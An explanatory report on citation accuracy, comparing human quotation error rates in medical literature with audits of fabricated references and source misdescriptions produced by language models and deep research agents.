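# How accurately language models describe the papers they cite, and whether their errors lean one way

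## What can be wrong with a citation, and how often do human authors get it wrong?

A citation points the reader to another work that should support a statement. That statement is the *citing claim*, and *citation fidelity* is how closely citing claims match what the cited sources say. Researchers have measured the fidelity of human authors since the 1980s, mostly in medical journals. The same question now applies to language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to produce new text, because many people leave searching, summarising and citing to them. Some people use them to draft literature reviews, and others to find the case against a claim. Both groups need to know how often the citations are wrong, and whether the errors are random or tend to favour one side of a dispute.

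A language model can write a reference from memory, with only its training to connect that reference to a real document. Many research tools therefore use *retrieval*, in which software fetches documents for the model to read as it writes. A *deep research agent* is a system that runs many searches by itself and writes a long report with citations. Retrieval gives a model less reason to invent a source because it has real ones to cite, but it does not guarantee that the model will describe them correctly. Human authors also misdescribe articles they have in front of them, so their error rate is the obvious baseline for judging models.

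### Kinds of error

Suppose a review article on sleep says, "In a trial of 412 adults over 65, melatonin shortened the time they took to fall asleep by nine minutes (Okafor and Lind, 2016)." If nobody published such a trial, the reference is a *fabricated citation*. If the trial exists but the reference list gives the wrong year and an identifier for a different paper, it is a *corrupted citation*. A reader can still find the trial by searching for its title, and the sentence may describe it accurately. If the reference is correct but the trial found no effect, the sentence is a *misdescription*, a claim that attributes to a real source something it does not contain. The medical literature calls this a quotation error. A reader has to read the paper to find this error, because looking up the reference only confirms that the paper exists.

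The line between fabricated and corrupted citations is less clear than the example suggests. A reference with a real title, the wrong authors and a dead identifier could be classed as either. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a study of the references that AI writing tools produce, calls both "citation hallucination". It also lists the ways researchers have scored them. Some mark each reference right or wrong, while others set a threshold or weight the fields that are wrong.

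A writer citing the sleep trial could misdescribe it in several ways. They could reverse the finding ("melatonin did not help"), inflate its strength or scope ("melatonin cures insomnia"), or move it to another population or method ("a survey of shift workers showed"). A subtler error is the secondary quotation, which credits a paper with a claim it only repeats from another source. If Okafor and Lind cite an earlier survey in their introduction for the claim that a third of older people sleep badly, a later writer who credits that figure to Okafor and Lind makes this error.

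*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) collects several examples of citation errors from earlier studies. One group of authors wrote that the blood lead levels of their human subjects were below those usually associated with kidney failure, but their source was a study of rats, in which the kidney failure persisted after lead levels had fallen to normal. Other authors reported no link between serum retinol and cancer, though their source had looked only at breast cancer. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark that plants errors in real papers, has examples from physics and astronomy. In one, an upper bound becomes a lower bound. In another, a purely observational study becomes something "predicted by hydrodynamic simulations". A third raises the share of metal-rich stars with a cold Jupiter from 14.3% to 16.5% and changes nothing else in the sentence.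 Because these errors are artificial, they can't be used to estimate how often human authors make such mistakes, but they illustrate how little of the text a misdescription needs to change.

Medical researchers usually grade misdescriptions as *major* or *minor*. An error is major if the source contradicts the citing claim, fails to substantiate it or is unrelated to it. An error is minor if the claim is inexact but keeps the sense of the source. A common example is writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some researchers count secondary quotations as minor errors, but Mogull keeps them separate because nobody had traced the statements further to see whether they were accurate.

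The label "minor" can mislead readers who want to know which way errors lean. Mogull's criteria count the retinol case as minor, along with every other oversimplification or generalisation and any conclusion that the cited authors were unwilling to draw. These are exactly the errors that make a finding look bigger than it was, whereas a wrong patient number may not lean either way.

### What to divide by

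Published error rates differ partly because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose the sleep review has 50 references and cites them 80 times, and 12 of those citations misdescribe their source. Two references are misdescribed twice and eight are misdescribed once, so the errors affect 10 references. The 80 citations are attached to 60 statements, and 6 of the 12 bad citations accompany another citation that does support the statement.

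| Unit | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that misdescribe their source | 12 of 80 | 15% |
| Errors set against references | 12 to 50 | 24% |
| References with at least one error | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Statements with no source that supports them | 6 of 60 | 10% |
| Papers with at least one error | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Every row describes the same review. One reference can have many errors, so the 24% is not really a percentage. Mogull mentions an article that cited a single reference 13 times.

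Rates per paper need the most care because they can be much higher than rates per citation. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared four conference venues in 2021 and 2025 and looked for references to articles that do not exist in the journal or proceedings named. At some venues, up to 6% of published papers had at least one. If each of those papers had exactly one, and every paper at the venue listed 50 references, roughly one reference in 800 would be of this kind. Similarly, if 1% of citations contained an error and each paper had 80 citations, more than half of all papers would contain an error, provided the errors were independent.

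### The human baseline

The studies of human citation errors all use the same laborious method. Researchers take references or passages from published articles, obtain the cited works, and compare the two.

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 such studies published between 1985 and 2013. They estimated that 25.4% of references had a quotation error (95% confidence interval 19.5 to 32.4) and 11.9% had a major one. They wrote that about six references would be completely wrong in an article with 50. Error rates in the individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%.

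Two years later Mogull estimated a much lower error rate. He kept only the 15 studies designed to represent medicine or one of its specialties, and he removed secondary quotations wherever the data allowed. His main change was to divide the number of errors by the number of quotations. Most of the original studies had divided it by the number of references, as in the second row of the table above. Four studies had reported both counts, with an average of 1.66 quotations per reference, and Mogull used that ratio to estimate the number of quotations in the studies that had not counted them. The 804 errors he included came to 24.1 per 100 references, but 14.5% of an estimated 5,535 quotations. Nearly two thirds of the errors were major.

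The largest and most recent analysis is Baethge and Jergas (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, which extends their earlier work to 46 studies and 32,074 quotations from texts published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are inaccurate (14.1 to 20.0). The rate was 8.0% for major errors, 7.8% for minor errors and, in the 18 studies that reported them, 5.3% for secondary quotations.

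| Review | Studies | Denominator | Secondary quotations | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | mostly references | included | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | quotations, partly estimated | mostly removed | 14.5% | 9.4% (521 of 5,535) |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | quotations, partly estimated | included | 16.9% | 8.0% |

The drop from 25.4% to 16.9% came from the change in method, not from more accurate quotation. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to their original 28 studies, they got 17.0%. Their regression of error rates on the year of the quotations also gave a slope of almost exactly zero, so on this evidence authors in the 2010s quoted no more accurately than authors in the 1980s.

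The lower figures may also be a little too low. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of their studies. The pooled error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the rest. Mogull's data have a similar gap. The combined error rate is 21.3% for the five studies with an actual count of quotations and 11.5% for the ten with an estimated count. One orthopaedic study with a very high rate accounts for part of the difference, but without it the 21.3% falls only to 17.5%.

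A likely explanation is that many of the older studies recorded only one result, often the worst, for a reference that the article had quoted several times. This counts at most one error per reference, while the estimated denominator includes every quotation. In the sleep review, this would mean dividing 10 by 80 and reporting 12.5%, when the true rate is 15%. Baethge and Jergas call their own approach conservative. A reasonable reading of the medical evidence is that between one in six and one in five quotations has something wrong with it, and that 8 to 10% are badly wrong.

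That range is for the average, and individual studies vary more widely. The 2025 analysis gives a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 46% for where the result of another such study might fall. Some of this spread is real. Mogull found that error rates in two samples of orthopaedic journals, taken about a year apart, differed by a factor of two, but journals that appeared in both samples had similar rates each time, so the choice of journals probably matters a good deal. Some of the spread also comes from differences between raters. Studies that measured agreement between raters mostly found it good, with an average kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But the one study in the 2015 review that measured agreement separately for each grade of error found a kappa of just 0.26 for minor errors. Raters can agree that a source contradicts one sentence and still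 disagree about whether another sentence oversimplifies. Comparing a language model's error rate with the 16.9% therefore means little unless both numbers use the same rules and the same denominator. No per-paper comparison is available, because Baethge and Jergas dropped the one they had planned when too few studies reported the figure.

There is less evidence outside medicine, but it looks broadly similar. *MyCites*, a proposal for a system to flag inaccurate citations, quotes a study of 306 citations in ecology. The cited article did not support the claim at all in 7.2% of them, and was open to other readings, including the opposite one, in a further 11.1%. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used computers to compare citing and cited sentences on a scale too large for human readers. Citations were more faithful when the cited paper was recent, accessible and close to the citing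 author's own field. When there was an intermediary paper between the citing paper and the original, the citing paper tended to be more faithful if the intermediary was too, as one would expect if people copy descriptions from each other.

An earlier study by Baethge, cited in the 2025 analysis, found that 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the message of the paper that contained them and 74% were of intermediate importance. The quotations pooled in the 2025 analysis date from 2022 or earlier, and Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last to be largely unaffected by AI.

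### Which way human errors lean

None of the three reviews sorted errors by direction. Jergas and Baethge wrote in 2015 that it was unknown whether quotation errors occur at random. They suspected, partly from their own experience as readers, that authors sometimes take from a paper what they want to find, but they had no data on this. Brewin (2023), in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, states that investigators frequently find that published errors favour the authors' hypotheses. His statement covers faults of method, statistics and interpretation as well as citation, so it gives only general support to the idea that misdescriptions of cited papers lean one way.

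Brewin also distinguishes between distorting a literature by citing selectively and distorting it by misdescribing the papers cited. Selective citation can distort a literature even when every sentence is accurate.

The best-known study of citation in a disputed field found mostly the first kind of error. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. This is the *target conclusion*, the conclusion in dispute. Greenberg, a neurologist, gathered all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that made a statement about it. He extracted the 675 citations behind those statements and coded each as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the extraction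 for 17% of the papers.

Of the ten papers with original data on the belief, four supported it and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group. Loyalty to a laboratory does not explain the imbalance, since two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as all four supportive ones. Authors left out the critical data even though nobody had published a rebuttal of them. Greenberg then simulated a network without this bias, in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical papers available at the time. Five of the six critical papers rose to the same standing as the supportive ones.

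Misdescriptions were rarer, and those Greenberg reports favoured the belief. One paper had found no β amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients, and the precursor in only a "few fibres" of the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. Greenberg calls this *citation diversion*, and he found that over ten years the three citations gave rise to 7,848 chains of papers citing papers. He concedes that whether the data "confirm" the belief is perhaps open to interpretation, but one of the three papers also generalised the finding to fibres in which the source had found nothing.

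He also found 27 papers making a related claim, that the protein builds up before any other abnormality appears, with 37 citations to support it. Nine of those citations were to papers that didn't address the claim. Others were to papers that had proposed it as a hypothesis, which the citing authors presented as fact. Grant applications had similar problems. Nine funded proposals to the US National Institutes of Health contained 23 citations to the original data, and only one of those presented critical findings as critical.

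The counts for selective citation are large and one-sided, and *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in another field. It maps the citations among 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the lungs, where an article that questioned whether the operation works had received just two. The counts for misdescription are small. Greenberg marks three diversions in a network of 675 citations, and because 636 of the 675 were supportive, a careless error would usually appear in a sentence that favoured the belief. He also studied only one claim, which he chose for its importance to patient care, not at random.

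Misdescription is much more prominent in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019), a study of how articles that attack a popular idea are later cited. Their example was the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know they are being observed, which goes back to studies at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s. Letrud and Hernes took three well-cited critiques, from 1978, 1992 and 2000, and retrieved 613 peer-reviewed articles that cited one of them. They each read and classified the articles separately, and coded an article as neutral when they could not agree.

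| Critique | Citing articles | Affirm the effect | Neutral | Reject it | Cite the critique as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Kaul, 1978 | 277 | 197 | 63 | 17 | 189 |
| Jones, 1992 | 140 | 103 | 19 | 18 | 60 |
| Wickström and Bendix, 2000 | 196 | 168 | 23 | 5 | 155 |
| Total | 613 | 468 | 105 | 40 | 404 |

About two thirds of the articles that cited a critique of the Hawthorne effect (404 of 613) used it as support for the effect. Jones had concluded that there was "slender or no evidence" of the effect in the factory data, but 60 articles cited him as support for it.

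The figure of 404 affirming articles is startling, but a stricter coder would accept fewer. Most of the 404 did not state that Jones or the others had found a Hawthorne effect. They mentioned the effect as something a study should guard against and cited a critique as the reference. Letrud and Hernes count this as implicit support, and also count articles that cited a critique only to explain what the term means. Some critiques are also easier than others to mistake for support. Franke and Kaul reanalysed the factory data without testing for the effect and only briefly endorsed the effect's critics, whereas Jones's whole paper was about the effect.

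The 66% is also not comparable with the 17% from the medical reviews, because Letrud and Hernes chose papers that were likely to be misquoted. Both reviews by Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of a single source from their main estimates because researchers may pick such a source for its history of misquotation.

Letrud and Hernes's counts can't show whether citation errors lean one way, because all three papers they examined were critical of the effect. An author who mistakes a critical paper's stance can only mistake it for neutral or supportive, so every such error favors the myth, even if the author was just careless. Showing a lean would also require counting how often authors cite supportive papers as critical. Letrud and Hernes did not do this, and Greenberg reports no errors in that direction but did not set up a matched comparison. Their counts do show that a reader who followed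 the citations would have come away with more confidence in the target conclusion than the sources justified.

Neither study can show why authors got these citations wrong. Greenberg writes that the invented facts in his network arose either deliberately or through "scholarly negligence", and the text of a paper looks the same in both cases. He adds that many authors may not have known of the critical data, which no review article mentioned. Letrud and Hernes think a major explanation is that authors failed to read or understand the critiques. They also point out that selection could skew their sample without anyone making an error, because someone persuaded by Jones has little reason to bring up the Hawthorne effect again and so never appears among the 613. They cannot rule out that such people are the majority.

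A person's citations can lean one way even when that person knows the contrary evidence first-hand. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, a researcher on children's language problems recalls citing three twin studies in talks that all pointed to a strong genetic component. A fourth study, from 2005, found something very different. The researcher had collaborated with its authors and knew the results well, but left it out of the talks for a year or two and noticed the omission only when a review article made it necessary to check the literature.

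## How often do language models cite works that do not exist?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely every possible token is to come next, based on the text so far, and picks one of the more likely ones. This procedure doesn't include looking up references. References list their parts in a standard order (names, year, title, journal), and the training text supplies names and phrases that usually go with the topic, so the output looks like a reference whether or not the paper exists.

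Whether a work cited by a language model exists depends a good deal on how often the work appeared in the training text. Many papers cite U-Net, a method for analysing medical images, so after that title one set of authors and one year are far more probable than any others. For a paper that only two people have cited, no continuation is much more probable than the rest, so the likeliest author may be someone who publishes a lot in the field, and the likeliest title a string of the field's usual terms. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, could find no trace, for example, of an article cited in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. The citation was to "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*.

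The problem is worse for recent papers, which have had little time to collect citations. Papers published after a model's training data ends are missing from that data altogether. When Xu and colleagues asked models for references, 28% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025.

### What models produce in tests

The early figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that do not exist, according to Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

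Xu and colleagues tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They asked each one for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science, then searched for every title in bibliographic databases, Google Scholar and the open web. They counted a reference as invalid if no title they found was more than 90% similar. About half of the 331,809 references were invalid. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, 14.23%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the highest, 94.93%. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for Grok-4-Fast. When given a mix of 50 valid and 50 invalid references, the models classified 38% correctly on average, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

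The task probably pushes these rates up, because a model told to give 30 references may produce 30 even if it did not learn that many from its training text. Xu and colleagues call their figures a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as rates for ordinary use. They also turned on web search in some runs and saw no consistent benefit, but the third-party service they used may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. Their results are therefore better evidence of how models cite from memory than of how they cite with search.

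A small observation in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* shows how much the set-up matters. Every attempt to get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fabricated citation failed, although the references it gave had extra words, wrong authors and dead identifiers. Extra words in a title could be enough to fail the 90% test, so some of GPT-5's 51% may be corrupted citations of real papers. Such citations are unlikely to account for most of the 51%, since Xu and colleagues checked 400 invalid references from all the models by hand and disagreed with the software on only eight.

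Most people now use models that can search. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with their vendors' search tools on. Each model received the title and first author of 931 real papers and had to return the full reference in BibTeX, a format that stores details such as authors, year and journal in separate fields. Because the models started from real titles, the test measures how often they get the details of a real paper wrong and provides little evidence about how often they invent papers.

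Across all three models, 83.6% of the fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. The errors were less serious than the second figure suggests, because more than 60% of the faulty fields were missing, often the issue number or the DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give an article). Only 1.8% of all fields had invented content. However, the researchers counted the author field as correct if the first author's surname matched. Requiring all the surnames to match would have lowered accuracy on that field from 91% to 80%.

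Search did not remove the advantage of famous papers:

| Papers | Fields correct | References fully correct, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

The models searched for over 97% of the recent papers, so failure to search cannot explain the drop in accuracy. They may have found the right page and copied it incorrectly, or relied on memory after searching, but the vendors' interfaces do not show which. Gemini's accuracy fell much less than the others', with 83% of fields correct on recent papers, compared with 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude. Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty references were wholesale mix-ups, in which the model returned the details of a different paper.

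The same researchers built a correction tool, clibib, which takes an identifier or title and fetches the publisher's record without using a language model. When they gave each model its own draft and the fetched record to reconcile, the share of correct fields rose to 91.5% and the share of fully correct references to 78.3%. The models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right. Letting GPT-5 and Claude call the tool while they were searching worked less well. It raised their field accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3% and made 4.8% of correct fields wrong.

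These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers built much of the answer key with clibib, so the tool was partly graded against its own output. In the more successful setup, the lookup also started from the web address or DOI in the benchmark's data, and someone checking a doubtful reference may have neither.

Rao and colleagues checked the web addresses that models cite. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. They describe these figures as lower bounds, but a real page that no longer opens and was never archived would also count as hallucinated. A reference to a real document can also give a wrong address, which would make the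 reference corrupted, not fabricated.

They conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models that do a single round of search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses, so the higher rate is mainly evidence about that product. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler systems. Four OpenAI search models gave no dead links to pages that had once existed. Real search results should include a few, so these models may have composed some addresses from memory, though each supplied only 300 to 400 addresses.

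Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool called urlhealth, which tests whether a web address opens and whether the archive has a copy, and let them revise their answers to 435 questions. They report that the share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. But their more detailed table lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final addresses as likely hallucinated and another 0.6% as dead. The tool also could not classify between 10% and 20% of each model's addresses. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked only to software. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, benefited much less because it kept giving addresses that the tool had already flagged.

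The newest models in these tests are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the rates apply to systems available up to spring 2026.

### What reaches published papers

Authors use models for only some of their references, and some authors check those references. As expected, citations of nonexistent works are therefore far less common in print than in tests. It is hard to say how much less common, because the totals from the two largest audits look irreconcilable.

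Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked references in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free library of biomedical articles, and published their analysis as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software fetched the database record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. It then filtered the mismatches, searched four databases for the remaining titles, and counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one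 in 277 by early 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three servers for *preprints*, papers that authors post before or without peer review. A small share of references always fails such a search, because the software misread the title or the databases do not cover the source. The share that failed was roughly flat until late 2022 and then climbed. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as ordinary error and the excess as fabrication by language models, without trying to identify individual fabrications. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

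| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million from PubMed Central | 2.5 million from three preprint servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References checked | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier | 111 million |
| What they counted | Individual titles found in no database | Rise in unmatched titles above the level before 2023 |
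| Result | 4,046 over the whole period | 146,932 projected for 2025 |

The gap remains when the preprint servers are left out. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about 8,100 of the roughly 12,700 fabricated references for August 2025 were in PubMed Central, the library that Topaz and colleagues also searched. Papers in the PubMed Central sample list about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means about 14 fabricated references per 100 papers. Topaz and colleagues' rate for the end of 2025 is about 0.5 per 100 papers. The two audits differ by a factor of more than 25 on the same kind of paper.

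The identifiers probably explain much of this. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed number, which excluded 23% of the total, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so it could enter their audit only if someone had attached another paper's number. Most fabrications were therefore probably among the excluded 23%. Their filters also removed doubtful cases. They estimated that 91% of the system's flags were correct but, as Practical Neurology notes, did not measure how many fabrications it missed.

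Zhao and colleagues' larger total also has weaknesses. It assumes that the trend through August continued for the rest of 2025, and its biggest component is scaled up from a 10% sample. It also assumes that ordinary matching failures would have stayed level without language models. That assumption has decent support, since the excess is larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts have more of the vocabulary typical of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. Their estimate is the better guide to the scale of the problem, though it can't be used to identify which references are fake, and the *Lancet* count is better read as a minimum.

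Topaz and colleagues found only one or two fabricated references each in 2,564 of their 2,810 papers, and neither audit suggests that a few terrible papers account for the rise. The typical case is one bad reference in an otherwise normal list, which a reviewer is unlikely to notice. There are extreme cases, such as a 2025 article on urinary surgery in which 60% of 30 checked references were invented and credited to real urologists.

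In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 39 of 94 researchers admitted pasting in BibTeX entries without checking them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. In bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals, they found that 85% of the fabricated references remained in the journal versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

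### Conference audits, and what a title search misses

Smaller audits have the advantage that people checked the suspicious references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three conferences on language technology run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a February 2027 conference, covered research on computing education. The table also includes the conferences that Xu and colleagues audited alongside their model tests.

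| Audit | Field | Papers affected earlier | Papers affected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology (ACL) | 20 of 7,236 in 2024 (0.3%) | 275 of 10,606 in 2025 (2.6%) |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | High-performance computing | None in 2021 | 13 of 353 in 2025 (3.7%) |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education | None in 2021–2024 | 14 in 2025 and early 2026 |
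| Xu and colleagues | AI and computer security | 0.9% a year on average, 2020–2024 | 1.6% in 2025 |

All four show a rise in 2025, but their percentages are not comparable. Sakai and colleagues searched only for references that mentioned ACL venues or arXiv, and stopped checking a paper after its first confirmed fabrication. The high-performance computing audit included real papers with reworded titles.

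The last row also suggests that AI isn't to blame for every non-existent reference, because more than half of the 2025 rate was already there before the jump. One wrong title, for a real paper on a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers. Xu and colleagues traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that hosted the original. Bad references also persist because people copy them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent works that Google Scholar lists because other papers cite them.

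Title searches can also undercount bad references, because they miss those that pair a real title with false details. Of the 30 bad references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 13 were entirely invented, while 17 attached false authors, and sometimes a false year or venue, to a real title. One of the 17 credited a real paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Zhao and colleagues' method, which checks only titles, would miss all 17. Such cases are the majority in this sample, but the sample is tiny, and Zhao and colleagues argue that they are few compared with the totals they report.

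These audits check only whether a cited paper exists, so they cannot detect a citation that misdescribes a real one. Misdescription was already far more common among human authors than fabrication is now. Baethge and Jergas put it at 16.9% of quotations in medicine, compared with a fabrication rate of 0.27% of references in PubMed Central. One figure counts quotations and the other counts references, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. An author who checks only that every reference exists can therefore still miss the more common problem.

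### Who gets the credit

When fabricated references name real researchers, they tend to name prominent ones. Zhao and colleagues tried to link the author names in unmatched arXiv references to real researchers. The names were 22% less likely than those in genuine references to belong to anyone with a publication record. The researchers who could be identified had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Male names were also more common, by 6.4 percentage points, a result that Zhao and colleagues call suggestive. The skew toward prominent researchers would be expected if models are most likely to produce names that occur often in their training text.

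Papers that cite nonexistent works tend to come from newcomers. Before 2023, their last authors had published between 27% less (PubMed Central) and 73% less (SSRN) than last authors on comparable papers. By 2025, these newcomers had largely caught up in output.

The genuine references in the affected papers also favoured prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models suggested many of these too. If so, the effect on who gets credit would be much larger than the effect of the fabricated references alone. Their suspicion is plausible, but they matched the comparison papers on date, field and length of reference list, not on the authors' experience. Newcomers may cite the best-known names in a field with or without a model's help.

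## How often do language models misdescribe real sources, and why?

Finding a misdescription requires reading the source, and a single study may cover thousands of citations. Researchers therefore use another language model, called a *judge*, to do most of the reading. The judge receives a claim and the text of the source it cites, and decides whether the source supports the claim. Judges make mistakes too, so error rates measured this way are estimates.

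### From a working link to a supported claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as deep research agents on questions from two public benchmarks. Their software split each report into sentences, paired the sentences with their citations and fetched the cited pages. It tested whether each link opened. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts, numbers and dates. Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with these results:

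| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens | 94.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 100% (GPT-5.4) |
| The page is relevant | 80.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| The page supports the claim | 38.9% (GPT-5 Mini) | 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

For each of the eleven, the share of supported claims was between 19 and 49 percentage points below the share of relevant pages. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 48% of cases. A reader who clicks on a link and glances at the page would miss most of these errors. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% on support, compared with 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2 (59%). The three open-source models wrote a cited report in at most 40% of attempts, and the cited pages supported between 24% and 51% of the claims.

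Some of the failures are less serious than they sound. The judge rejected a claim if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even where it may have been meant only for the last one. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they do not report how often its verdicts matched their own.

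The samples may also be smaller than they appear. The paper gives a total of 130 questions, but completion rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% cannot come from 130 attempts. They fit 30 attempts per model, or a multiple of 30.

### When the right source is on the list but the citation is wrong

A report can list a source that supports a statement but cite a different one for it. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues designed an audit that separates this fault from a lack of evidence. They put 303 questions to the public websites of several search and deep research products. The results describe those products as of 27 August 2025. Software split each answer into statements and built two matrices. The *citation matrix* records which sources each statement cites. The *support matrix* records which of the listed sources support it, as judged by GPT-5.

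Suppose an answer about melatonin makes three statements and lists sources A, B and C:

| Statement | Cites A | Cites B | Cites C | A supports | B supports | C supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It helps people fall asleep sooner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. It does not lengthen total sleep | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. It is safe to take for ten years | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer has four citations. Two of them, A and B for statement 1, match a 1 in the support matrix, so *citation accuracy* is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The support matrix contains three 1s and the answer cites two, so *citation thoroughness* is 67%. No source supports statement 3. Source B supports statement 2, but the answer cites C, so a reader who follows the citation will find no support there and may wrongly conclude that the statement is baseless.

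| Product | Accurate citations | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| You.com Deep Research | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| You.com search | 68.3% | 51.6% |
| Bing Copilot search | 65.8% | 48.7% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| Perplexity search | 49.0% | 83.4% |
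| GPT-4.5 search | 39.8% | 90.4% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 search | 31.4% | 69.7% |

The paper's abstract reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, a slightly narrower range than its tables show. The paper's text gives Gemini 40.3%, not 50.3%. GPT-5 ranks both first and last, depending on whether it ran in deep research or ordinary search mode, so product design evidently matters a good deal.

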